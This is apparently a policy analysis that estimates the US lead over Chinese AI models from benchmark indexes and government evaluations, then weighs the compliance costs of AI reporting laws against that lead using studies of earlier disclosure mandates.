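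The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It scored 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model in Epoch's data up to September 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record when Kimi K3 was released, at 162.5. At 14 points a year, the 5.2-point gap equals 0.37 years, or 4.4 months.

We can check this without the trend line by finding when an American model first reached K3's level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so on March 5, also 4.4 months before K3. But K3's score has a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7. The American lead would be seven months at the bottom of that range and less than three months at the top.

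The same date-matching, applied to some earlier Chinese models in Epoch's data, gives these lags:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First US model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 17, 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 8.6 |
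| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | 4.4 |

The lag has risen and fallen with individual releases rather than shrinking steadily. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI, covering models up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The one-month lag for DeepSeek-R1 falls outside that range, which shows how much a single comparison can depend on the version of the scores and how models are matched.

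Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, beating the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This puts the American frontier 16.7 points ahead of K3, or about 14 months at a rate of 14 points per year.

That figure overstates the lead, because K3 was nearly four months old by then and Chinese developers had released newer models, including its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese models gained 14 points a year in the meantime, the gap in November was about 12 points, or ten and a half months. American progress had also been faster than the trend, with Fable 5.2 scoring about six points above the line. When developers advance faster than 14 points a year, dividing the gap by 14 gives too many months. American developers had passed K3's level eight months before Fable 5.2 appeared, and the interval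 would be shorter if measured against a stronger Chinese model.

A second composite index comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. Its October revision scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. By early December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 and trailed Fable 5.2 by 18 points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year can't be used to convert these gaps into months, because the two indexes use different scales, but on both indexes the American lead is well above its July level.

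None of these measurements is precise enough to detect a small slowdown caused by regulation. A two-week delay equals about half a point on Epoch's scale, while the uncertainty range for K3 is five points wide. Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure that Epoch reported in November. Epoch changed its statistical method that month, which changed the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. It did so to get better-founded uncertainty ranges, according to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

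### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, CAISI found them behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

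In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to a CAISI evaluation covered in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail. Evaluators downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

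| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
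| Building attacks on a browser's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 points on PortBench. Both benchmarks test software engineering, but CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained on its problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found that the model performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software benchmark.

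Training on published problems cannot explain all of this pattern, since ExploitBench is public and the gap there is also large. Difficulty also matters, because when every model gets nearly full marks, as in the mathematics test, the scores cannot show that one model is better. Someone who looked only at the mathematics and science rows would conclude that China had caught up.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one exercise, K3 started with access to a simulated company network and completed a 32-step attack on it in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports.

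CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip export controls, so it has a stake in how Chinese progress is judged. Its estimates are nevertheless close to Epoch's. CAISI estimates a lag of eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2, while date-matching on Epoch's scores gives 8.6 and 6.9. The two organizations use some of the same public tests, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate.

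### Kimi K3's first place

K3's reputation in July rested heavily on one leaderboard, the Frontend Code Arena, where people compare web pages and interfaces that two models have built from the same request and vote for the one they prefer. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. The Decoder notes that it was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. The head of Arena, which runs the leaderboard, said that K3 might be the biggest release of the year (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

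The scores work like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another has an expected vote share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that voters should prefer its page about 57 percent of the time, which is a real but modest advantage on a commercially useful task.

The ranking also covers a narrow skill. A voter can see whether a page looks good and responds to clicks, but not whether the code is secure or whether the model could maintain a large program for a week. K3 solved about 39 percent of the expert-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. The order of American models also changes with the subject. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering.

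Broader tests in July put K3 close to the top, but not first. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its general index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot may have chosen benchmarks that favored its model, but Fable 5 still came out ahead.

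### Weeks, months and percentages

In June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, and the available measurements supported his estimate. CAISI had estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and in July it reported a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, also within his range. In April Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, had told a congressional commission that Chinese models tended to be "about half a year behind" (Lohn 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

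A month after Sacks spoke, many observers thought the lead had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) warned that tougher safety rules could slow American labs just as China accelerated, but said newer American models could restore some of the lead. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

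Estimates that put the US lead at a matter of weeks depend on which American model is used for comparison. Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, and the two models are less than half a point apart on Epoch's index. But another American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had already reached that level in March, so the national lead should be measured from then.

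The choice of measurement matters for the competitiveness claim. To eliminate an eight-month lead in two years, a rule would have to slow American developers by about a third. Eliminating a 4.4-month lead would require a slowdown of about 18 percent, and eliminating a seven-week lead would require less than 7 percent. Even the smallest of these slowdowns is a large effect for a reporting requirement, but it is much easier to imagine than the others.

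Gaps measured in percentages are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months. In 2025 many writers cited Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena's chatbot leaderboard had shrunk from about 9 percent in January 2024 to about 2 percent in February 2025. The gap had narrowed, and DeepSeek-R1's short lag on Epoch's index confirms that it had become small. But the percentages have no fixed meaning, because the leaderboard's zero point is arbitrary. For example, K3's 48-point advantage over Fable 5 is 2.9 percent of Fable's score. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut that to 1.8 percent, even though the votes and the 48-point gap would stay the same.

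Newer claims have the same problem. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", although the AI Index had reported a smaller one twenty months earlier. That same month, the best Chinese model scored 21 percent below the best American one on Artificial Analysis's revised index. Such percentages don't show how long China would need to catch up.

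### What distorts the measurements

Public rankings leave out models that developers have not released. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, pointed out that K3's July rankings excluded Anthropic's Mythos. CAISI had access to a preview of Mythos, which scored 57 on ExploitBench, compared with 38 for Anthropic's best public model and 21 for GLM-5.2. Unreleased models should count if the lead means what a country's developers can do, but not if it means what customers can buy.

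Release dates cause a related problem, because developers finish training a model weeks or months before the public can use it. In an online discussion from the spring of 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher. Another put the true gap at about six months, replying that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Outsiders rarely know when training ended, so they can't reliably correct for the delay.

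Government decisions also affect release dates. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026 and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Such delays shorten the US lead in released models but do not necessarily slow research, so release dates alone are not enough to measure how much a rule has held developers back.

Tuning to benchmarks makes a model look stronger than it is in ordinary use. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, and distillation from a stronger model can raise scores on familiar tasks more than on new ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60 percent of it used private tests or held-out answers, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also added harder tasks, so tuning may not account for all of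 the change.

Chinese models have scored well on some private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on a set of office tasks, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574. The tasks use private documents, so tuning alone does not explain K3's strength. However, the rating does not reflect that K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

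### Other meanings of a lead

The estimates above compare the best model from each country. Among open-weight models, China leads. Counterpoint Research notes that in July 2026 the only open-weight models above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index were the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The closest non-Chinese open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38. Lohn told the commission that American companies had once led in open models too but had lost that lead.

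The US and China also compete over how widely their models are used. Lohn argued that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies are racing to spread free models that are good enough for many purposes. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data in-house. A country could therefore trail in capability and still supply much of the world's AI. Low prices have helped Chinese developers gain users, but that advantage is no longer secure. 虎嗅网 reports that in December Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01.

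China also has more companies near its own frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Epoch's data give this view some support. Within a month in the summer of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released a model that scored between 155 and 158. If one of these companies failed, China's position would change little.

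The American advantage is much larger in total compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who uses them, and Chinese developers can rent capacity abroad. Still, a rival's release of one good model does not erase a lead in installed chips, and requiring developers to publish a safety framework does not reduce it.

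## Estimates of what reporting rules cost developers

There seems to be no public record of how many hours any American AI developer has spent on transparency requirements. The published figures are forecasts, and most range from a few hundred to a few thousand hours a year per company. This tenfold difference matters little, because even the highest forecast is tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends. A reporting rule is more likely to slow a developer down by delaying the release of a finished model than through the hours spent complying.

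### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also writes the chip export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports on large AI models and computing clusters. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

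A company would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, would have had the same duty. The Bureau would then have sent questions about training plans, cybersecurity, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up questions. The answers would have been confidential, and companies could have released models without waiting for the Bureau to read them.

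In its Federal Register notice (2024), the Bureau estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, the average would be 333 hours a year each, or 83 hours a quarter, about two weeks' work for one person. Fewer companies would mean a higher average, such as 1,000 hours a year each for five companies. The Bureau does not explain in the notice how it arrived at the total.

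President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. The quarterly reports never began, so nobody could compare the estimate with real filings.

### The industry's objection

Trade associations replied that the estimate was far too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, filed on behalf of computer and internet companies, argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) wrote that its members had found such reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". Will Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet among the other objectors.

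Neither CCIA nor SIIA offered its own figure. The industry had some experience to draw on, because the Bureau had sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. The objection is plausible, since two weeks a quarter is not much time to collect and check answers from security, research and legal staff. But without a figure, readers can't tell how many hours the associations thought the reporting would take.

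Both associations supported the aims of the rule and asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. If most of the work is in preparing each report, annual reporting would have cut the burden by up to 75 percent. These requests were aimed at making reporting cheaper, although SIIA added that a balanced rule would help keep American innovation from falling behind.

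The only dollar figure Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan told a trade publication that the reports could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Pundi X does not train frontier models, so the figure is an outsider's guess.

### Rinehart's test with language models

Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, used chatbots to get a second estimate of the hours a company would need to comply with the Commerce rule. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule. Their estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He repeated the exercise for two sets of California privacy rules and concluded that official projections were probably too low.

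These estimates are weak evidence because a chatbot playing a compliance officer isn't drawing on time sheets or experience of filing such a report. It produces a plausible number from what people have written about other rules, and a differently worded prompt might produce a different number. Close agreement among the three chatbots would not have proved much either, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

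The answers also only partly support Rinehart's conclusion. ChatGPT's figure for the Commerce rule is below the official average and Grok's is close to it, so only Claude's suggests a large underestimate. In March 2025 Rinehart wrote that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but in June he wrote instead that they often came close to the official figures and expected higher costs in later years. He did call all of these estimates "heroic" and presented the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

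His criticism of official estimates is better supported. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burdens. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgment of individual analysts and seldom checked the results afterwards. The Commerce figure could therefore be much too low or much too high.

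Rinehart also estimates much higher costs for a different set of rules, California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which he says could cost between $31 billion and $49 billion over ten years if every covered business had to comply. The total is so large because it covers 52,326 businesses. For the related rule on risk assessments, the state's economists assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business, which adds up to $354 million in the first year. A frontier law that applies to perhaps a dozen companies can require far more work from each and still cost much less in total.

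### The state laws and the EU code

No state appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law would cost developers. Fiscal analyses in state legislatures usually cover the state's own spending.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a second chatbot exercise, in which leading language models estimated from the text of New York's RAISE bill how much work it would require of a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. Rinehart compared the first-year burden to one full-time employee, who works about 2,080 hours a year.

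The bill given to the models was stricter than the law New York ended up with. It required regular outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the later amendments, which brought the act closer to California's law. Rinehart's range is therefore probably too high for New York and California. It may suit Illinois better, which does require audits.

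The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, gives no cost estimate. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the code only calls for "significant investment of time and resources" in assessing and reducing the gravest risks. The article also quotes a cost estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. But that estimate is for "high-risk" systems, a separate legal category that depends on what an AI system does, such as screening job applicants.

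The most detailed European estimate predates the code. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced a draft by the European Parliament, which the nonprofit regarded as the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it added up three items:

| Item | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Five extra staff for just over five months, at San Francisco salaries | €644,000 |
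| External testing | 30 days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, support staff and fees, with a 90 percent chance of having to repeat it all | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | A flat sum, taken largely from a European Commission study | €360,000 |

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the nearly €2 billion The Future Society estimated a developer would need to invest in such a model. The share is 1.34 percent for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

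The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its percentage depends heavily on the total it chose for comparison. That total, €2 billion, includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, although a company uses the same cluster for many models. The €1.4 million is 3.4 percent of the €41 million that the analysis allowed for a year's salaries, almost fifty times its share of the €2 billion.

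Its estimate of the work is high, at about 4,600 hours per model, or five people working for just over five months. That is more than any of a critic's chatbot estimates for the RAISE bill, yet a group that favored regulation still considered the cost negligible. Most of the time goes into testing, which the American state laws mostly leave to the developer's own framework.

### From hours to dollars

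The table below converts the American estimates into dollars at two hourly rates that Rinehart cites. California's economists used the lower rate, $56.40, which blends the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. The higher rate, $395, is what a contract software engineer charges.

| Estimate | Hours in the first year | At $56.40 an hour | At $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, ChatGPT | 280 | $15,792 | $110,600 |
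| Commerce rule, official average | 333 | $18,781 | $131,535 |
| Commerce rule, Claude | 1,140 | $64,296 | $450,300 |
| RAISE bill, highest answer | 2,810 | $158,484 | $1,109,950 |

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $190 million a day. The lowest cost in the table equals seven seconds of this spending, and the highest equals about eight and a half minutes. About $2 billion of the expenses were non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding them would add only about a minute to the eight and a half minutes.

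Even if the Commerce estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be trivial for a company the size of Anthropic, which was spending at a rate of $70 billion a year. At $395 an hour, a reporting rule would have to require about 1.8 million hours of work to use up 1 percent of that. This is the full-time labor of about 850 people and more than 600 times the highest estimate for the RAISE bill.

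### From dollars to months

Money is only a rough guide to speed, because a developer may be short of something that money can't quickly buy. The effect on competition with China can be written as

loss of lead = d + s × T

where d is a one-off delay in months, s is the fraction by which the rule slows development, and T is the number of months the rule has been in force. A slowdown of 1 percent for 24 months costs 0.24 months of the lead, or about a week. A slowdown of 10 percent for the same period costs 2.4 months, more than half of the 4.4-month lead that Epoch's index gave in July 2026. The formula assumes that Chinese developers keep to their previous pace.

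If progress depends only on spending, two years of reporting would shorten the lead by about 17 minutes, since the highest cost in the table is 0.0016 percent of Anthropic's annual rate (s = 0.000016). This estimate is surely too low, because it assumes the company can replace an hour of a leading researcher's time for $395.

A harsher assumption is that progress depends on a core team of 100 researchers who do all the reporting themselves. The team works about 208,000 hours a year. If reporting takes 2,810 of those hours every year, s is 1.35 percent, and the lead shrinks by 0.32 months, or ten days, over two years. Even this calculation leaves out the drop in work that the models predicted after the first year, and in practice lawyers and policy staff would do much of the reporting. To slow the team by 10 percent, the rule would have to take up 20,800 hours a year, the full working time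 of ten researchers.

A two-week delay to releases makes d equal to 0.46 months, the same delay that a 1.9 percent slowdown would cause over two years. No estimate of the slowdown from paperwork comes close to that unless the company's scarcest people do the work. Whether a rule delays releases therefore matters more than how many hours the report takes.

### When paperwork delays a model

Paperwork delays a model's release only if everything else is ready first. Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on April 15, after six weeks of testing and product work. If staff write the safety report during testing and finish it on April 10, it doesn't delay the release, even if it took hundreds of hours. If a report that took the same number of hours still needs another week of legal review on April 15, the release slips by seven days and d is 0.23 months.

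Under the state laws, only the release report has a deadline that depends on the launch date. Developers file incident reports after something goes wrong, and they send summaries of internal risk and hire auditors on a separate timetable. Notices under the Commerce proposal were due every January, April, July and October, so compliance could have cost ten times the official estimate without delaying a release.

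The final test results are the most likely cause of delay, because a company can't summarize them until it has them. It can shorten the delay by drafting the rest of the report earlier. Most frontier developers already publish a system card at launch, which California accepts as the report. For these companies, d is only the extra time that the legal duty adds to writing a document they were already producing. Cost estimates don't measure that time, and actual release dates are a better guide to it.

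A late release could also slow the next model, making part of d a lasting slowdown, if the company needed the revenue to pay for chips or learned a great deal from how customers used the model. But its researchers can keep using the finished model internally before release, so most of their work can continue.

### What the estimates leave out

An average wage is a poor measure of the demands on senior staff's attention. The head of a research group may spend only 20 hours on a safety report, but that could delay a decision about the next training run if both fall in the same week. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer in Illinois must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of what employees have reported through its anonymous channel. Reading the summary takes little time, but dealing with a serious report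 in it could take a lot.

The effects of legal caution are even harder to measure, because an estimate in hours includes the lawyers' meetings but not the effects of what the company decides in them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework. Lawyers may respond by asking for another round of tests, which takes time, or by advising the company to promise less, which takes no time but makes the framework less useful.

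Each additional state's filing probably adds less work than the first. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that California's and New York's laws have identical scopes apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, so a company can reuse most of its text. If California, New York and Illinois each required the full 2,810 hours, the total would be 8,430 hours, or a year's work for about four full-time employees. The company would still have to keep up with three agencies' forms and rule changes, and that work grows with every state that passes a law.

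No one has published a price for the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028. The Future Society puts the cost of one demanding external evaluation, without a repeat, at about €216,000, roughly half of which is the time of the company's own staff. The comparison is rough because that evaluation tests one model, while an Illinois audit covers a whole company's compliance. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, a combination few firms can offer.

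A shortage of auditors could make audits slow and more expensive. When SB 53 still contained an audit requirement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the draft delayed audits to let the "nascent industry" of AI auditors grow. Even a $5 million fee would be less than 40 minutes of Anthropic's spending, so the larger cost is likely to be the time engineers spend explaining their systems to the auditor.

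The burden relative to revenue is heavier for companies just above the revenue threshold, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. The top figure in the table, $1.11 million, is 0.22 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and the same cost would have been 1.1 percent of revenue for a developer at that level. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase in the threshold among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

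In Illinois, the audit requirement will begin only 90 days after a developer first qualifies, and a young company may not have a compliance department by then. SIIA raised a similar concern about start-ups in its comments on the Commerce rule, although the Bureau expected the rule to cover only well-resourced companies. This fixed cost is unlikely to change the American lead in the short run, because that lead depends on the largest developers. The cost could matter later if it discouraged a new company from competing with them, but a start-up that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run can probably afford one or two more employees.

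## Studies of earlier disclosure and regulation mandates

Estimates of compliance hours leave out how companies and investors react to a rule. A company may invent less if rivals can read about its work, and investors may put their money elsewhere. Economists have measured such reactions to older mandates through natural experiments, in which a law happens to cover some firms but not other, similar ones. Several studies found that regulation reduced innovation, mostly among small or young firms. None of the studies concerns frontier AI, and the laws they examined required very different things.

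### European firms that had to publish their accounts

The closest precedent is the European Union's rule that companies must publish their financial statements. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, with results revised in 2025) studies the rule's effect on innovation. Limited-liability firms must publish a balance sheet, an income statement and a management report that covers strategy, business risks and research. Each country may exempt smaller private firms, up to a ceiling that was around €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees for much of the period. In many countries an exempt firm publishes only an abridged balance sheet but must still prepare full accounts for its shareholders. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of publishing accounts rather than preparing them. Estimates of the paperwork burden leave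 this effect out.

A direct comparison of firms that publish with firms that don't would mislead, because larger firms are more likely to do both: publish and innovate. Breuer and colleagues compared whole industries instead. A threshold of 50 employees catches more firms in a labor-intensive industry than in a capital-intensive one, and countries set their thresholds at different levels. For each country and industry, the economists calculated the share of firms that would have to report fully if that industry had the same mix of firm sizes everywhere in Europe. They then estimated

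innovation = β × reporting share + country-year effect + industry-year effect

The two added effects control for anything that makes a whole country, or one industry across Europe, more inventive in a given year. The innovation data came from a confidential Eurostat survey of firms in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

When the share of firms that had to report rose by 10 percentage points, the share of innovating firms fell by 1.8 points, or about 5 percent of the average. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16 percent, but total innovation spending in the industry did not measurably fall.

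These results are compatible because the average gives every firm equal weight, while the total depends mainly on the biggest spenders. Suppose nine firms spend €100,000 each on innovation and a tenth spends €10 million. If the nine each cut their spending by 20 percent, they spend €180,000 less in all, and the tenth can offset this by spending 1.8 percent more. Spending then falls by an average of nearly 18 percent per firm, although the total is unchanged.

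The estimate for total spending is imprecise, which makes the finding less reassuring. For the same increase in reporting, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 percent to a rise of about 23 percent.

Publishing accounts can hurt an innovator by letting outsiders see what is profitable. Once a small manufacturer in a lucrative niche publishes its profit margin, a larger company can see that the niche is worth entering, and customers and suppliers can see how much room there is to bargain. Competitors may also learn from the management report which products are worth copying. The manufacturer then expects to keep less of the profit from its next invention and has less reason to work on it. In a survey that Breuer and colleagues cite, 48 percent of European private firms said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts. The pattern of innovation also fits this explanation, since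 firms introduced fewer products and processes of their own but no fewer imitations.

Other firms gained from the same disclosures. When the share of firms required to report rose by 10 percentage points in an industry's supplier and customer industries, the share of innovating firms in that industry rose by about 1.25 points. Large firms benefited most. Those with 250 or more employees did not become significantly less likely to innovate, and as a group they spent more.

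A second test came from Germany, where only 5 to 10 percent of limited-liability firms obeyed the publication rule until 2007. The government then introduced enforcement and escalating fines, and compliance rose above 90 percent. Using data on more than 20,000 firms from 2002 to 2013, Breuer and colleagues compared local markets (one industry in one county) by their share of limited-liability firms. Innovation fell more where that share was high, and this time total spending fell too. The decline came mainly from markets with very few firms, where innovators lost their secrecy but had few local rivals whose accounts they could read in return. Profit margins and the share of sales from new products also tended to fall.

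The reform took effect shortly before the financial crisis, which could have caused a similar decline. But firms in the most affected markets reported fewer financing problems, and the result held when the economists accounted for exposure to a troubled German bank.

American evidence is similar. Breuer and colleagues discuss two studies of EDGAR, the system US regulators used to put company filings online in the 1990s. One found that firms cut their innovation spending and patented less once their filings were easier to get, while the other found that total patents in an industry rose.

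Europe's largest firms must always publish their accounts, so the thresholds in the European study change only what smaller firms disclose. Large firms may have gained simply because they could read newly public accounts while their own duties stayed the same. The study therefore doesn't show how a large company reacts when it first has to disclose something, which matters a great deal for AI. The survey also counts any product or process that is new to the firm as an innovation and doesn't measure its value.

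### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

A rule can also discourage firms from growing large enough to be covered by it. French firms take on additional labor duties when they reach 50 employees, including a health and safety committee, a union representative and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) examines whether firms just below the threshold avoid inventions that would push them over it.

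The economists followed 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007, all with 10 to 100 employees when first observed. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with size but dipped just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so the economists ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturers that exported. Firms usually patented more when foreign demand for their products grew, and a 10 percent larger market raised patents by about 1.1 percent. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less.

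To get from this dip to a national figure, Aghion and colleagues modeled the duties as a tax on profit, at a rate τ, for every firm above the threshold. In the model, the tax weakens the link between a firm's size and its patents. The strength of that link above the threshold, divided by its strength below, is

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where η describes how steeply costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. The measured ratio was 0.949. With η at 1.5 the exponent is 2, so τ is about 2.6 percent. The model then gives a loss of 5.7 percent of all innovation, enough to lower France's yearly growth from about 1.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

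The dip is solid evidence, but the estimated 5.7 percent loss depends heavily on the model. The loss is 2.9 percent if η is 2 and 9.2 percent if η is 1.3. τ is also uncertain, and half of the simulated losses fall outside roughly 1 to 10.5 percent. The loss consists of incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues found no such effect on radical patents, which they identified by later citations and the novelty of the text.

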